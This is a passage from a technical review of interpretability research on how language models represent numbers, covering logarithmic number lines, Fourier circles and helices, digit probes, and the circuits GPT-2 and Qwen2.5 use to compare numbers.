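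Cacioli also checked whether numeral length could explain the pattern. Log magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances with digit count held constant, while digit count accounted for 8% to 15% with log magnitude held constant. This is better evidence than the letter control, because many of the 26 numbers have equal length. But digit count is a crude measure of how similarly numerals are spelled. For example, 200, 300, 500 and 700 differ from one another by a single character, and the analysis didn't include edit distance.

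### Jumps, tangles and changes of task

A smooth curve does not capture the extra distance between numbers where a numeral gains a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compares smooth logarithmic distance with a version that adds a fixed jump between 9 and 10 or between 99 and 100. The version with the jump fitted better in every main layer of all six models tested. The jump between 9 and 10 explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance.

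The difference between the smooth version and the version with a jump was largest around 100. For numbers from 70 to 130 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the best correlation was 0.44 for the smooth version and 0.68 with the jump. In Mistral, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.32. So a logarithmic curve that fits the whole range from 1 to 1000 well can still fit a short part of it badly. Extra tokens can't fully explain the jump, because Llama 3 adds none at either boundary.

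Representations of numbers in ordinary text are even less orderly. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from web pages and grouped them by order of magnitude, from units to hundreds of millions. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, the best linear probes predicted the group with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69. But the groups' average states didn't form a line. Capturing 90% of their variance took four or five principal components, and the first showed no clear order. By contrast, the average states for a table's columns lay almost entirely along one component.

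Much of the difference from Cacioli's result is probably due to the text in which the numbers appear. In a fixed sentence, little varies except the number, whereas a web page may use numbers as prices, dates or phone numbers, so a group's average also reflects how its numbers are typically used. Yuchi and colleagues saw a similar drop in probe accuracy from template sentences to scientific papers.

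The spacing may also depend on what the model is doing with the number. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematical variant, Qwen2.5-Math, using sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and order. It looked for three patterns known from human reaction times. In the distance effect, the model represents two numbers less similarly as the difference between them grows, and in the ratio effect, it does so as their ratio grows. In the size effect, 8 and 9 are more alike than 1 and 2. An evenly spaced line also produces a distance effect, so only the size effect clearly distinguishes a compressed line from an even one.

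BERT showed all three effects across its tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the size effect appeared in sentences like "A number bigger than two is three" but not in the "lower than" version, and in sentences about the next number but not the previous one. In that model, compression therefore seems to depend partly on context, even for single digits.

The numbers otherwise kept similar relative positions across tasks. After Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled the sets of states from different tasks to match as closely as possible, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. But in Qwen2.5-Math, the subspaces for most tasks overlapped little, so a direction for magnitude found in one task may work poorly in another.

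### Geometry that the model may not use

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, with a Weber fraction of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36). That is inside the human range, but the confidence interval is too wide to establish a close match. Mistral had similar geometry and was right 74.8% of the time, but its errors depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53.

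On durations and lengths, both models scored at chance (47% to 50%), even though the geometry for these quantities was just as logarithmic. Cacioli presents this as geometry without competence. But the questions mixed units, so a model had to convert units as well as compare quantities. The models' states for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than their states for different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but didn't run that version. The geometry may also come partly from the unit words, because seconds, minutes, hours and days are already in order of size.

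To test whether the models use the geometry, Cacioli trained a probe for log magnitude and pushed hidden states along the probe's direction during comparisons. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern is relatively weak, this changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of a random push. In layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of a random push in layer 13 and 2.3 times in layer 22.

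This suggests that the layer with the clearest geometry isn't necessarily the one that matters most for the answer. The late geometry could still matter, though. The probe had 4,096 weights and was fitted to only 26 numbers, so many different directions would have fitted equally well. By layer 23, attention may also have already moved the relevant information to the token where the model answers. The paper gives two values for the average change in Llama's layer 23, 0.001 and 0.011, and only the second fits the reported ratio.

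### Do the linear and logarithmic findings conflict?

Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode numbers linearly, while AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the spacing is compressed. Cacioli argues that both are right because the overall shape is logarithmic, but any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so linear probes can still recover values.

The conclusion seems correct, but the explanation doesn't fit the experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the logarithm of the number, so their "linear" result didn't imply that 1, 2 and 3 are as far apart as 1001, 1002 and 1003. Their numbers also covered much more than a short range. The jump at 100 shows that the curve isn't always smooth even over short ranges.

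A better explanation is that distances between hidden states mostly reflect the directions in which the states vary most, while a probe can also use directions in which they vary less. If the states for 1 to 1000 lay on a single straight line with logarithmic spacing, a linear probe for the number itself would reach an R² of only about 0.76. Real states vary in thousands of directions, and a probe can combine several of them to undo the logarithmic compression.

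In AlQuabeh and colleagues' results, the measured spacing depended on the method used to find the number line. When they switched from PCA to PLS, which looks for a line that follows the true values, β rose in all six models, including from 0.83 to 2.62 in Llama 2 7B. The models were the same, but PLS favoured a more even spacing. A linear probe's success is therefore weak evidence about spacing, and a linear probe may still read out the number itself accurately when distances are logarithmic.

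### Number frequency as a possible cause

The leading explanation for the compression is efficient coding, an idea from neuroscience. A system with limited capacity does best to represent the most common values most precisely. If the frequency of a number *n* is proportional to 1/*n*, the numbers from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1000 each occur about equally often in total. Each range therefore gets an equal share of the line, which makes the line logarithmic.

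Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about 6 million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that the frequency of a number *n* falls roughly as 1/*n*^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/*n* to produce approximately logarithmic spacing.

However, the theory doesn't match the measured spacing that well. In its simplest version, where each range gets space in proportion to its frequency, an exponent of 0.77 would give the three ranges about 18%, 30% and 52% of the line, and positions would follow *n*^0.23. Cacioli's best-fitting power for the models was about 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic, so the models compress large numbers more than this version predicts.

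Frequency alone doesn't arrange other words in a line either. Cacioli chose 26 nouns to which the model assigned about the same probabilities as the 26 numbers. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings (correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and were only weakly related to their frequency (0.04 to 0.17). If frequency shapes the number line, it probably stretches an order that the model learns from something else, such as the contexts in which numbers appear.

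In people and animals, estimates of larger quantities vary more, roughly in proportion to the quantity. A follow-up paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), tested for this pattern in language models by using the earlier data to measure how much the state for each number varied across the five sentences. If variability grew in proportion to the number, the exponent relating the two would be 1. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the exponent was −0.19 along the main magnitude direction, so the states for 1000 varied only about a quarter as much as those for 1. Across the full hidden state, it was −0.05.

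Cacioli concludes that the models share the geometry of biological number systems but not their noise. The benchmark exponent of 1 seems wrong for a logarithmic line, though. Weber's law follows either from an evenly spaced line with noise proportional to the number, or from a logarithmic line with constant noise, meaning an exponent of 0. The full hidden state comes close to 0, while the magnitude direction still departs from it. Variation across five sentences is also only a stand-in for noise. It correlated at about 0.84 with how common each number is, but larger numbers are also less common, so this can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

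Changing the training text would be a more decisive test. If a model saw large numbers as often as small ones and still spaced them logarithmically, frequency would not be the cause. None of these studies has done this, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a suitable method for a different question in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained models with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of text and, in one version, replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies. This kept each number as common as before but removed any connection with its context. A linear probe could identify a number's last digit well in the model trained on the original text, but only at chance level in the model trained on the altered text.

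They did not measure spacing. If the frequency of numbers is enough to produce a logarithmic line, the altered model should have one too. If its numbers are in no particular order, the line must depend on the words that appear around numbers in real text.

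## Numbers stored as circles and helices

On a compressed number line, large consecutive numbers are close together. The base-2 logarithms of 580 and 581 differ by only 0.0025, yet a model must distinguish the two numbers to add exactly. Several research teams have found that language models also place numbers on circles, where consecutive numbers can be far apart however large they are.

### One number on four circles

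A Fourier feature with period *T* turns a number *n* into two coordinates:

cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*)

Together they give a point on a circle, and the point returns to the same place each time *n* grows by *T*. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 47 and 587 share a point because they end in the same digit. The table gives the position of 47 on four circles of radius 1.

| Period | Remainder of 47 | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Distance from 47 to 48 |
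|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | −0.98 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Each number from 0 to 99 has its own point on the circle of period 100, so without noise that circle would be enough to identify the number. But neighbouring points are only 3.6° apart. If noise moves 47 from 169.2° to 180°, the circle gives 50. Points on the circle of period 10 are 36° apart, so the last digit can probably still be read as 7. The nearest candidates on the period-100 circle are then 47 at 169.2° and 57 at 205.2°, of which 47 is closer. Using both circles raises the error that can be tolerated on the period-100 circle from 1.8° to almost 18°.

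The circles of period 2 and 5 change the distances between numbers, even though the last digit already determines both remainders. For example, 7 and 8 are fairly close on the circle of period 10 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

All four circles repeat after 100, so 47 and 147 coincide on every one of them. A straight coordinate that grows with the number separates the two. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, use the word for a line combined with several circles, and they write the coordinates as

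*B*(*n*) = [*n*, cos(2π*n*/2), sin(2π*n*/2), cos(2π*n*/5), sin(2π*n*/5), cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10), cos(2π*n*/100), sin(2π*n*/100)]

For 47, this list is (47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19). They hypothesize that the hidden state for *n* is approximately *C* × *B*(*n*), where each column of the matrix *C* is the direction in the hidden state along which one of the coordinates varies.

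### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the model added along a slightly noisy number line, most errors should have been small, such as 831 or 834 in place of 833. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern of errors to Llama's on longer sums.

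Levy and Geva looked for digits inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by running the models on the numbers from 1 to 2000 and training a linear probe for each digit of the number. Each probe was trained to output the two coordinates of its digit on a circle of ten points. The angle of the output gives the digit, and the digits together give the number. They repeated this in other bases.

In base 10, the probes got every digit of an unseen number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from layer 3 on. Base 5 came next with 67% and 72%, and no other base got above 16%. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time, unsurprisingly, since 2,000 points on a circle are only 0.18° apart. Base 5 probably did well because 5 divides 10. The number 2 also divides 10, but a number in this range can have eleven binary digits, and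 the probes had to get them all right.

The result for Llama is more striking because 580 is a single token in that model. The same probes, trained only on numerals, also recovered numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty", 68.6% of the time at Llama's best layer.

A digit's circle differs slightly from a Fourier feature. On the tens-digit circle, 40 to 49 all sit at 144° and 50 jumps to 180°, while a Fourier feature of period 100 moves 3.6° with every number. The probes can't cleanly distinguish the two, because rotating the smooth circle back by 16.2° puts every number from 0 to 99 within 16.2° of its correct tens digit, inside the 18° cut-off between digits. A very precise smooth circle would therefore also pass this test. The errors don't distinguish them either, because a model with a precise small circle and an imprecise large one would also tend to miss by multiples of 10.

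Levy and Geva then changed the circles in Llama. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and negated both coordinates of one digit's circle at layer 3. This is a half turn, which adds 5 to the digit modulo 10, so changing the tens digit from 7 to 2 should produce 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a linear probe's direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore influence the output, but the intervention also made the negated component 19 times larger, the largest factor at which the model still wrote a number. The effect was presumably weaker at normal strength, perhaps because the model represents the number in other ways too.

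### Fitting a helix to three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea that models store numbers on smooth circles, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums, respectively. To choose the circles' periods, they ran GPT-J on the numbers up to about 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the model's internal states repeat at each period. They found clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, though the peak at 2 vanished when they extended the range by one number. They also included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens.

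At each layer, they reduced the states for the first number to 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to find the matrix *C* that best maps *B*(*n*) to those components, and converted the predicted components back to full-size states. The fit describes each state with nine coordinates instead of thousands of values.

To test the formula, they took a sum such as 12 + 30 and replaced the state at 12 with the state the formula gives for 47. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for 77 should rise. They measured this rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. For comparison, they also inserted the real state for 47, its first nine principal components, a fit with circles but no line, and a polynomial with nine terms. For addition and five other tasks, the table gives each substitute's largest effect at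 any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the real state's largest effect.

| Task | Principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

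For addition, the helix came closest to matching the effect of the real state, and the polynomial had less than half the helix's effect. Removing the helix directions from the states damaged addition about as much as removing the entire state. The formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit. It had no effect when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the nine coordinates aren't flexible enough to fit an arbitrary ordering of the numbers.

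The helix did worse than principal components on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J's states contain useful information that the helix formula leaves out. The smooth polynomial did as well as the helix on division by 5.

The circles-only fit came close to the helix on every task, perhaps because the circles also carry a good deal of information about size. Over the range 0 to 99, a sine wave with period 100 accounts for about 61% of the variance of a straight line. A wider range would better separate the contributions of the circles and the line, but the fit would also have to account for a break at 100, where GPT-J's first principal component jumps.

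### Reading exact integers from waves

If the states consist of waves, a probe built from waves should do better than a straight-line probe. Kadlčík and colleagues used such a probe for the integers 0 to 999. It starts from a fixed table with a column of sines and cosines for each integer. It learns to map both the table and the model's initial list of values for a token into a shared 100-dimensional space, then picks the integer whose column matches best.

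The fixed table matters because each model has only one such list per number. If 580 is left out of training, an ordinary classifier has no example from which to learn to recognise it. The probe can still identify 580 because the waves give it a predictable place among its neighbours. When the researchers shuffled the lists among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, moved from these initial lists to the hidden states of six Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 models. They took numbers from ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking, and tested the probes on numbers not used in training. Their new probe learns the period, phase and size of each wave. Wave-based probes were right more than 80% of the time in nearly every comparison and more than 90% in most. Results were weakest in the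 first and last layers.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on ordinary text also worked on made-up arithmetic prompts, but a probe trained on the arithmetic prompts didn't work on ordinary text. Most other results in this field, including the helix fit, come from made-up prompts like these.

Štefánik and colleagues also compared eight models by ranking the frequencies in each model's initial lists by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight. They picked 63 from the results because it was the largest number with perfect agreement. Still, agreement was much lower for other tokens that the models share. The codes are therefore similar in kind, but this doesn't mean that a state could be copied from Llama into Phi without translation.

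Longer numbers take several tokens, and the last token's hidden state also has to hold the earlier ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, which splits 830208 into 830 and 208, the probe could recover the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the probe could barely recover the token five places back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates hidden states into likely next tokens, recovered far less from the same states. A researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost this information.

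### Precise waves and correct arithmetic

Both teams argue that clean waves help models calculate. Kadlčík and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that involved a number their probe couldn't read. For addition, it was 41% in OLMo 2 13B and 8% in Llama 3 8B. These shares mean little unless we know how often the probe fails overall. If it failed on a fifth of all numbers, 36% of random pairs would include at least one number it couldn't read.

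Their repair experiment is more direct. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted the initial values of these four tokens until the probe read them correctly, without training the model on any arithmetic. Errors in additions involving the four fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. Four tokens are a very small sample, but we would expect this result if the model uses the same waves as the probe.

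Štefánik and colleagues intervened on the answer when a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, blending its hidden state with a pattern that their probe would decode as the correct result. At the best layers and settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This shows that the later layers can use the wave code, but not that blurry waves caused the mistakes, because the added pattern contained the right answer.

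OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, even though its initial number representations barely resemble waves and the sinusoidal probe decodes numbers from them poorly. A model can therefore add and subtract accurately without starting from wave-like representations. OLMo 2 32B may form waves in later layers, or it may calculate in some other way.

### Where the circles come from

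Part of the pattern comes from how often people write each number. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so the count of each number's appearances in a large body of text rises and falls with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found Fourier peaks at these periods in the counts and in every trained system they examined in *Convergent Evolution*, from word embeddings of the 2010s to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

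However, a Fourier peak doesn't guarantee a usable code, as Fu and colleagues prove with a simple construction. They write a number as 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit, and place it on a line at position *r* + *Bm*. With *B* = 0, all numbers ending in 7 sit together at 7. With *B* = 3, 47 lands at 19, and so does 61. The average positions for the ten last digits are still one step apart, so the Fourier peak is just as high, but the position no longer determines the last digit. A usable code needs the numbers sharing a last digit to form a compact group, as well as one separate from the others.

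Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that processes tokens strictly in sequence, on the same text. The LSTM's Fourier spectrum had a higher peak at period 10, but a linear probe could identify a number's last digit only at chance level, compared with about 87% accuracy for the transformer. So a Fourier spectrum alone, which several earlier studies relied on, is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about digits.

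The usable code seems to depend on the words and numbers around each number. Swapping the numbers in one text for those in another lowered the transformer's last-digit accuracy to about 36%. With the real words kept, accuracy was about 51% when each stretch of text could contain only one number and 79% when it could contain up to eight.

Tokenization can also produce circles, at least in models trained only on addition. When nine-digit numbers are split into three-digit tokens, each token of their sum wraps around to 0 after 999. For example, 789 + 456 leaves 245 in the last token and carries 1. Models trained on such sums learned circles from which probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the circles' periods varied between training runs. Which remainders were readable also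 depended on the base, and training in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation of why waves appear. In text, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that a word-embedding model trained on such a pattern must represent the months with sines and cosines. The months form a circle because they repeat, while years, which don't repeat, form an open curve with ripples. The predicted curves matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models, although the proof covers only the embeddings.

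The circle of months remained even after every count of two months occurring together was deleted, because other words, such as "ski", also follow the seasons, which keeps the months in their positions on the circle.

Their experiments concern months, years and places rather than integers. Applied to integers, the theory would explain why GPT-J's waves get larger as their period grows, but it wouldn't by itself explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The obvious candidate explanation for those peaks is the habit of writing numbers in base 10.

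### Circles and the compressed line

Cacioli treats the logarithmic line as the dominant structure and reports no sign of leftover periodic patterns, but did not test for them. The test was planned only if the logarithmic and similar curves fitted badly, and they never did. The choice of numbers would also have hidden a small circle. Of the 26 numbers, 16 end in 0, so they share a single point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and those circles add nothing to the distances between these 16 numbers.

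The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests that the line and the circles can belong to the same code. A wave so slow that it rises only once over the whole range is almost a straight line, and the two share up to 98.6% of their variance. A linear probe can combine this wave with a few faster ones to recover the value more closely. The line in a helix may therefore be the slowest wave. On this account, measures of overall distance mostly detect the slow waves because they are large, while a probe for the last digit can detect the small, fast ones.

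A hand-designed number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines a term for a number's logarithm with circles whose periods range from 0.001 to a trillion. This shows that the two parts are compatible, but not that training leads to them.

It's less clear whether the slow part is logarithmic. In GPT-J, the first principal component is close to a straight line from 0 to 99. In the four Qwen models of *NumerosityVLM*, a logarithmic curve fitted much better over almost the same range. The models and layers differ, so both results may be right. The distances between GPT-J's representations also grow more slowly than the differences between the numbers. This could come from logarithmic compression, but also from a straight line combined with circles, because the circles add distance between nearby numbers but add no more once two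 numbers are half a turn apart.

Models seem to use circular and straight-line representations of numbers for different tasks, which is the strongest reason to distinguish them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 even to work out which month comes six months after August, where a period of 12 would seem more natural. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relies largely on a single straight direction to compare two numbers, even though its number states lie on a curve.

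## How a model compares two numbers

Deciding which of two numbers is larger takes less information than adding them. A model doesn't need their exact values, so a number line of modest precision could be enough. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in models from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Later years in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and measured the probabilities it gave to the next two digits. Any number above 32 is a sensible ending to this example. On average, the total probability of the later years exceeded that of the other years by 81.7 percentage points.

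They then searched for the circuit behind this behaviour, a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. They used path patching, which copies activations from another prompt but lets them affect the output only along chosen connections. In the other prompt, the war began in 1701. A component that had been raising the probability of years after 1732 would now raise the probability of years after 1701, including wrong answers such as 1715.

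Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the circuit they found, seven attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years. To test the circuit, they gave parts of the model the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701, then measured the gap between the total probability of years after the original start year and that of the remaining years. The gap was still 72.7 points when everything outside the circuit received the changed sentence, but it fell to −36.6 when the circuit received it instead. Each MLP neuron raises or lowers the probability of a fixed set of years whenever it is active, and the correct order appears only when the effects of many neurons are added together.

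The heads' outputs also lie along a curve in order of year. This suggested that the MLPs might use this geometry, but Hanna and colleagues couldn't show that they do. Removing the main directions found by PCA made little difference. Removing all the year information that a linear probe could extract from the heads' output lowered the gap only to 64.7 points.

GPT-2 also used the circuit when the correct answer was an earlier year. When the prompt described a war that *ended* in 1732 and started in "17", the model again favoured later years. This looks more like a learned pattern of writing the later year second than a general ability to compare numbers.

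Models of similar size can use different components to compare numbers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that Pythia-160M uses five attention heads and an MLP component that also helps with subject-verb agreement. The paper contrasts this with two attention heads in GPT-2. But Hanna and colleagues had found that MLPs were essential in GPT-2 too, so part of the difference may come from the methods.

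### Comparing remembered facts

Many comparisons involve numbers that aren't in the prompt. To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", a model first has to recall two birth years. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues studied such questions in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With partial least squares, they predicted birth years from five directions in the hidden states, with an R² above 0.8 in all three models. They got similar results for death years and latitudes in Llama, the only model they tested on those.

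They then pushed the state at the end of the second name along the first of these directions. For birth and death years, this changed the yes-or-no answer much more often than a push in a random direction. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the advantage over a random push was small, but Llama could barely answer those questions even without a push, reaching 56% accuracy on its best prompt.

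These interventions show that the direction can affect the comparison, but the score counts any changed answer, even if it changed the wrong way. The models were also unreliable. Llama's accuracy on birth years ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the wording of the question, and Qwen's fell below 4% on one prompt. Guessing would give about 50%, so Qwen was probably often answering in the wrong form.

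### Interchange intervention accuracy

A stricter test starts with a proposed algorithm and predicts the result of each intervention. The researcher patches part of the hidden state and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of swaps that match:

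IIA = number of swaps with the predicted output / number of swaps

To find which part of the state to copy, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace to make the swaps succeed. For one direction *u* of length 1, the swap is

new state = old state + [*u* · (other state − old state)] × *u*

If the old state is (3, 5), the other state is (9, 1) and *u* is (1, 0), only the first coordinate changes, so the new state is (9, 5).

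*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of this method to Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. Alpaca's task was to say yes only if a price fell between two bounds. An algorithm that checks each bound separately and stores a yes or no for each reached an IIA as high as the model's own accuracy of 85%. An algorithm that measures the price's distance from the midpoint peaked at about 72%, against a baseline of about 60% for random directions. So Alpaca seems to store the results of its comparisons.

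A high IIA is more informative when it comes from one or two directions than when it comes from a very flexible search. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear directions with powerful non-linear maps and reached 100% IIA on a language model that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

### The comparison algorithm in Qwen2.5

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) worked out a much more detailed algorithm in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example and then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

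When the model picks the larger of two numbers, the relevant activations carry that number's position, not its value. In one test, copying these activations from a run on (99, 61) into a run on (12, 61) made the model answer 12, the number in the first position of its own prompt. If the activations had carried the larger number's value, the model would have answered 99.

To compare 60 and 10, the model first encodes the size of 60 along one direction in the layer 13 state at the last digit of 60. The coordinate along this direction rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. At the last digit of 10, a direction in the state represents the second number. In layer 14, an attention head attends from the last digit of 10 to the first number and copies the first number's size to that position.

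The head writes the first number along a new direction, almost at right angles to the second number's. The residual stream adds the two:

state = *v*₁ × *f*₁(first number) + *v*₂ × *f*₂(second number)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the directions, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ turn each number into a coordinate. If both numbers used the same direction and the same scale, 60 and 10 would add up to the same state as 10 and 60, and their order would be lost. With separate directions, each pair is a point on a plane, and a boundary separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger.

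Each MLP neuron in layer 14 covers part of this plane. Some compare the two numbers only within a limited range, while others detect when the numbers are in a particular range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into one that holds for all two-digit numbers, with positive activation when the second number is larger and negative activation when the first is. Their output lies along a single direction.

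Hindupur and colleagues identified twelve important neurons out of 37,888, six in each of two layers. When they swapped the plane but held these twelve at their old values, the swap worked much less often. This resembles GPT-2, where attention also moves a number and the partial responses of neurons add up to a comparison.

The table gives the IIA for swaps between prompts that differ in only one number. A swap succeeds if the model's answer begins with the first digit of the smaller number in its prompt. Without a swap, the model always gives the larger number.

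| What the researchers copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 13 state at the first number | 7.2% | – |
| Direction for the first number in that state | 94.0% | – |
| Direction *v*₁ in the attention head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| Direction *v*₂ in the layer 13 state at the second number | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
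| Whole layer 14 state at the second number | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Verdict direction in layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

Copying the plane, which has only two of the state's 3,584 dimensions, works almost as well as copying the whole layer 14 state. It works better when the full answer has to be right. By that measure, when the second number differs, copying the plane scores 94.0%, while the score for copying the whole state falls to 11.5%. The whole state includes the number's last digit as well as its size, and the model copies that digit into its answer. For example, copying the whole state from (55, 70) into (55, 33) produced 30, which combines the 3 of 33 with the 0 of 70.

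The first two rows are harder to explain because copying the whole state worked far less often than copying the direction alone, even though the whole state includes the direction. Something else in the state must counteract the direction. Copying the direction alone also creates an unnatural mixture, such as the size of 99 with the other features of 12. Because DAS trained the direction to make swaps succeed, it may have found a shortcut that depends on such mixtures. This is less of a concern for the plane, whose scores on the first digit are close to those of the whole state.

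The scores also suggest that the attention head isn't the only route for *v*₁. Copying *v*₁ in the head's output worked 46% of the time, but copying it in the residual stream, which also includes contributions from other components, worked 71% of the time. Hindupur and colleagues trained the verdict direction on swaps where the first number differed, and it transferred only partly to the other swaps.

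### Three numbers

With three numbers, the model seems to compare each number after the first with the earlier ones and store whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, it stores yes at 70 and no at 20. To make the comparison at the third number, it again adds the sizes along separate directions, this time in a three-dimensional space. Before the model answers, an attention head in layer 20 attends mainly to the position of the largest number.

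Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards and pick the first yes, which here would be 70. They haven't shown how the head does this or how the model then retrieves the number. The evidence is also weaker than for pairs, because the swaps changed the answer too rarely for IIA to be useful. The researchers instead measured how far each swap shifted the model's scores towards the predicted answer.

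### A curved representation with a straight direction

The layer 13 states for different numbers lie on a curve, as expected from the work on helices, but the model compares numbers mostly by using one straight direction through that curve. Similarly, the steps of a spiral staircase curve around, but height alone determines which of two people is further up. Even with a detailed description of the curve, a researcher would need an intervention to find out which part of it the model uses.

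Hindupur and colleagues linked the geometry to the answer where Hanna and colleagues had failed to, perhaps partly because they ran a different kind of test. Hanna and colleagues removed information and looked for damage to test whether a direction is necessary, while Hindupur and colleagues inserted information to test whether a direction is enough to change the answer. If a model can reach an answer in several ways, inserting information along one direction could change the answer even if removing that information does no damage. The Qwen result therefore doesn't show that the model needs these directions to compare numbers correctly.

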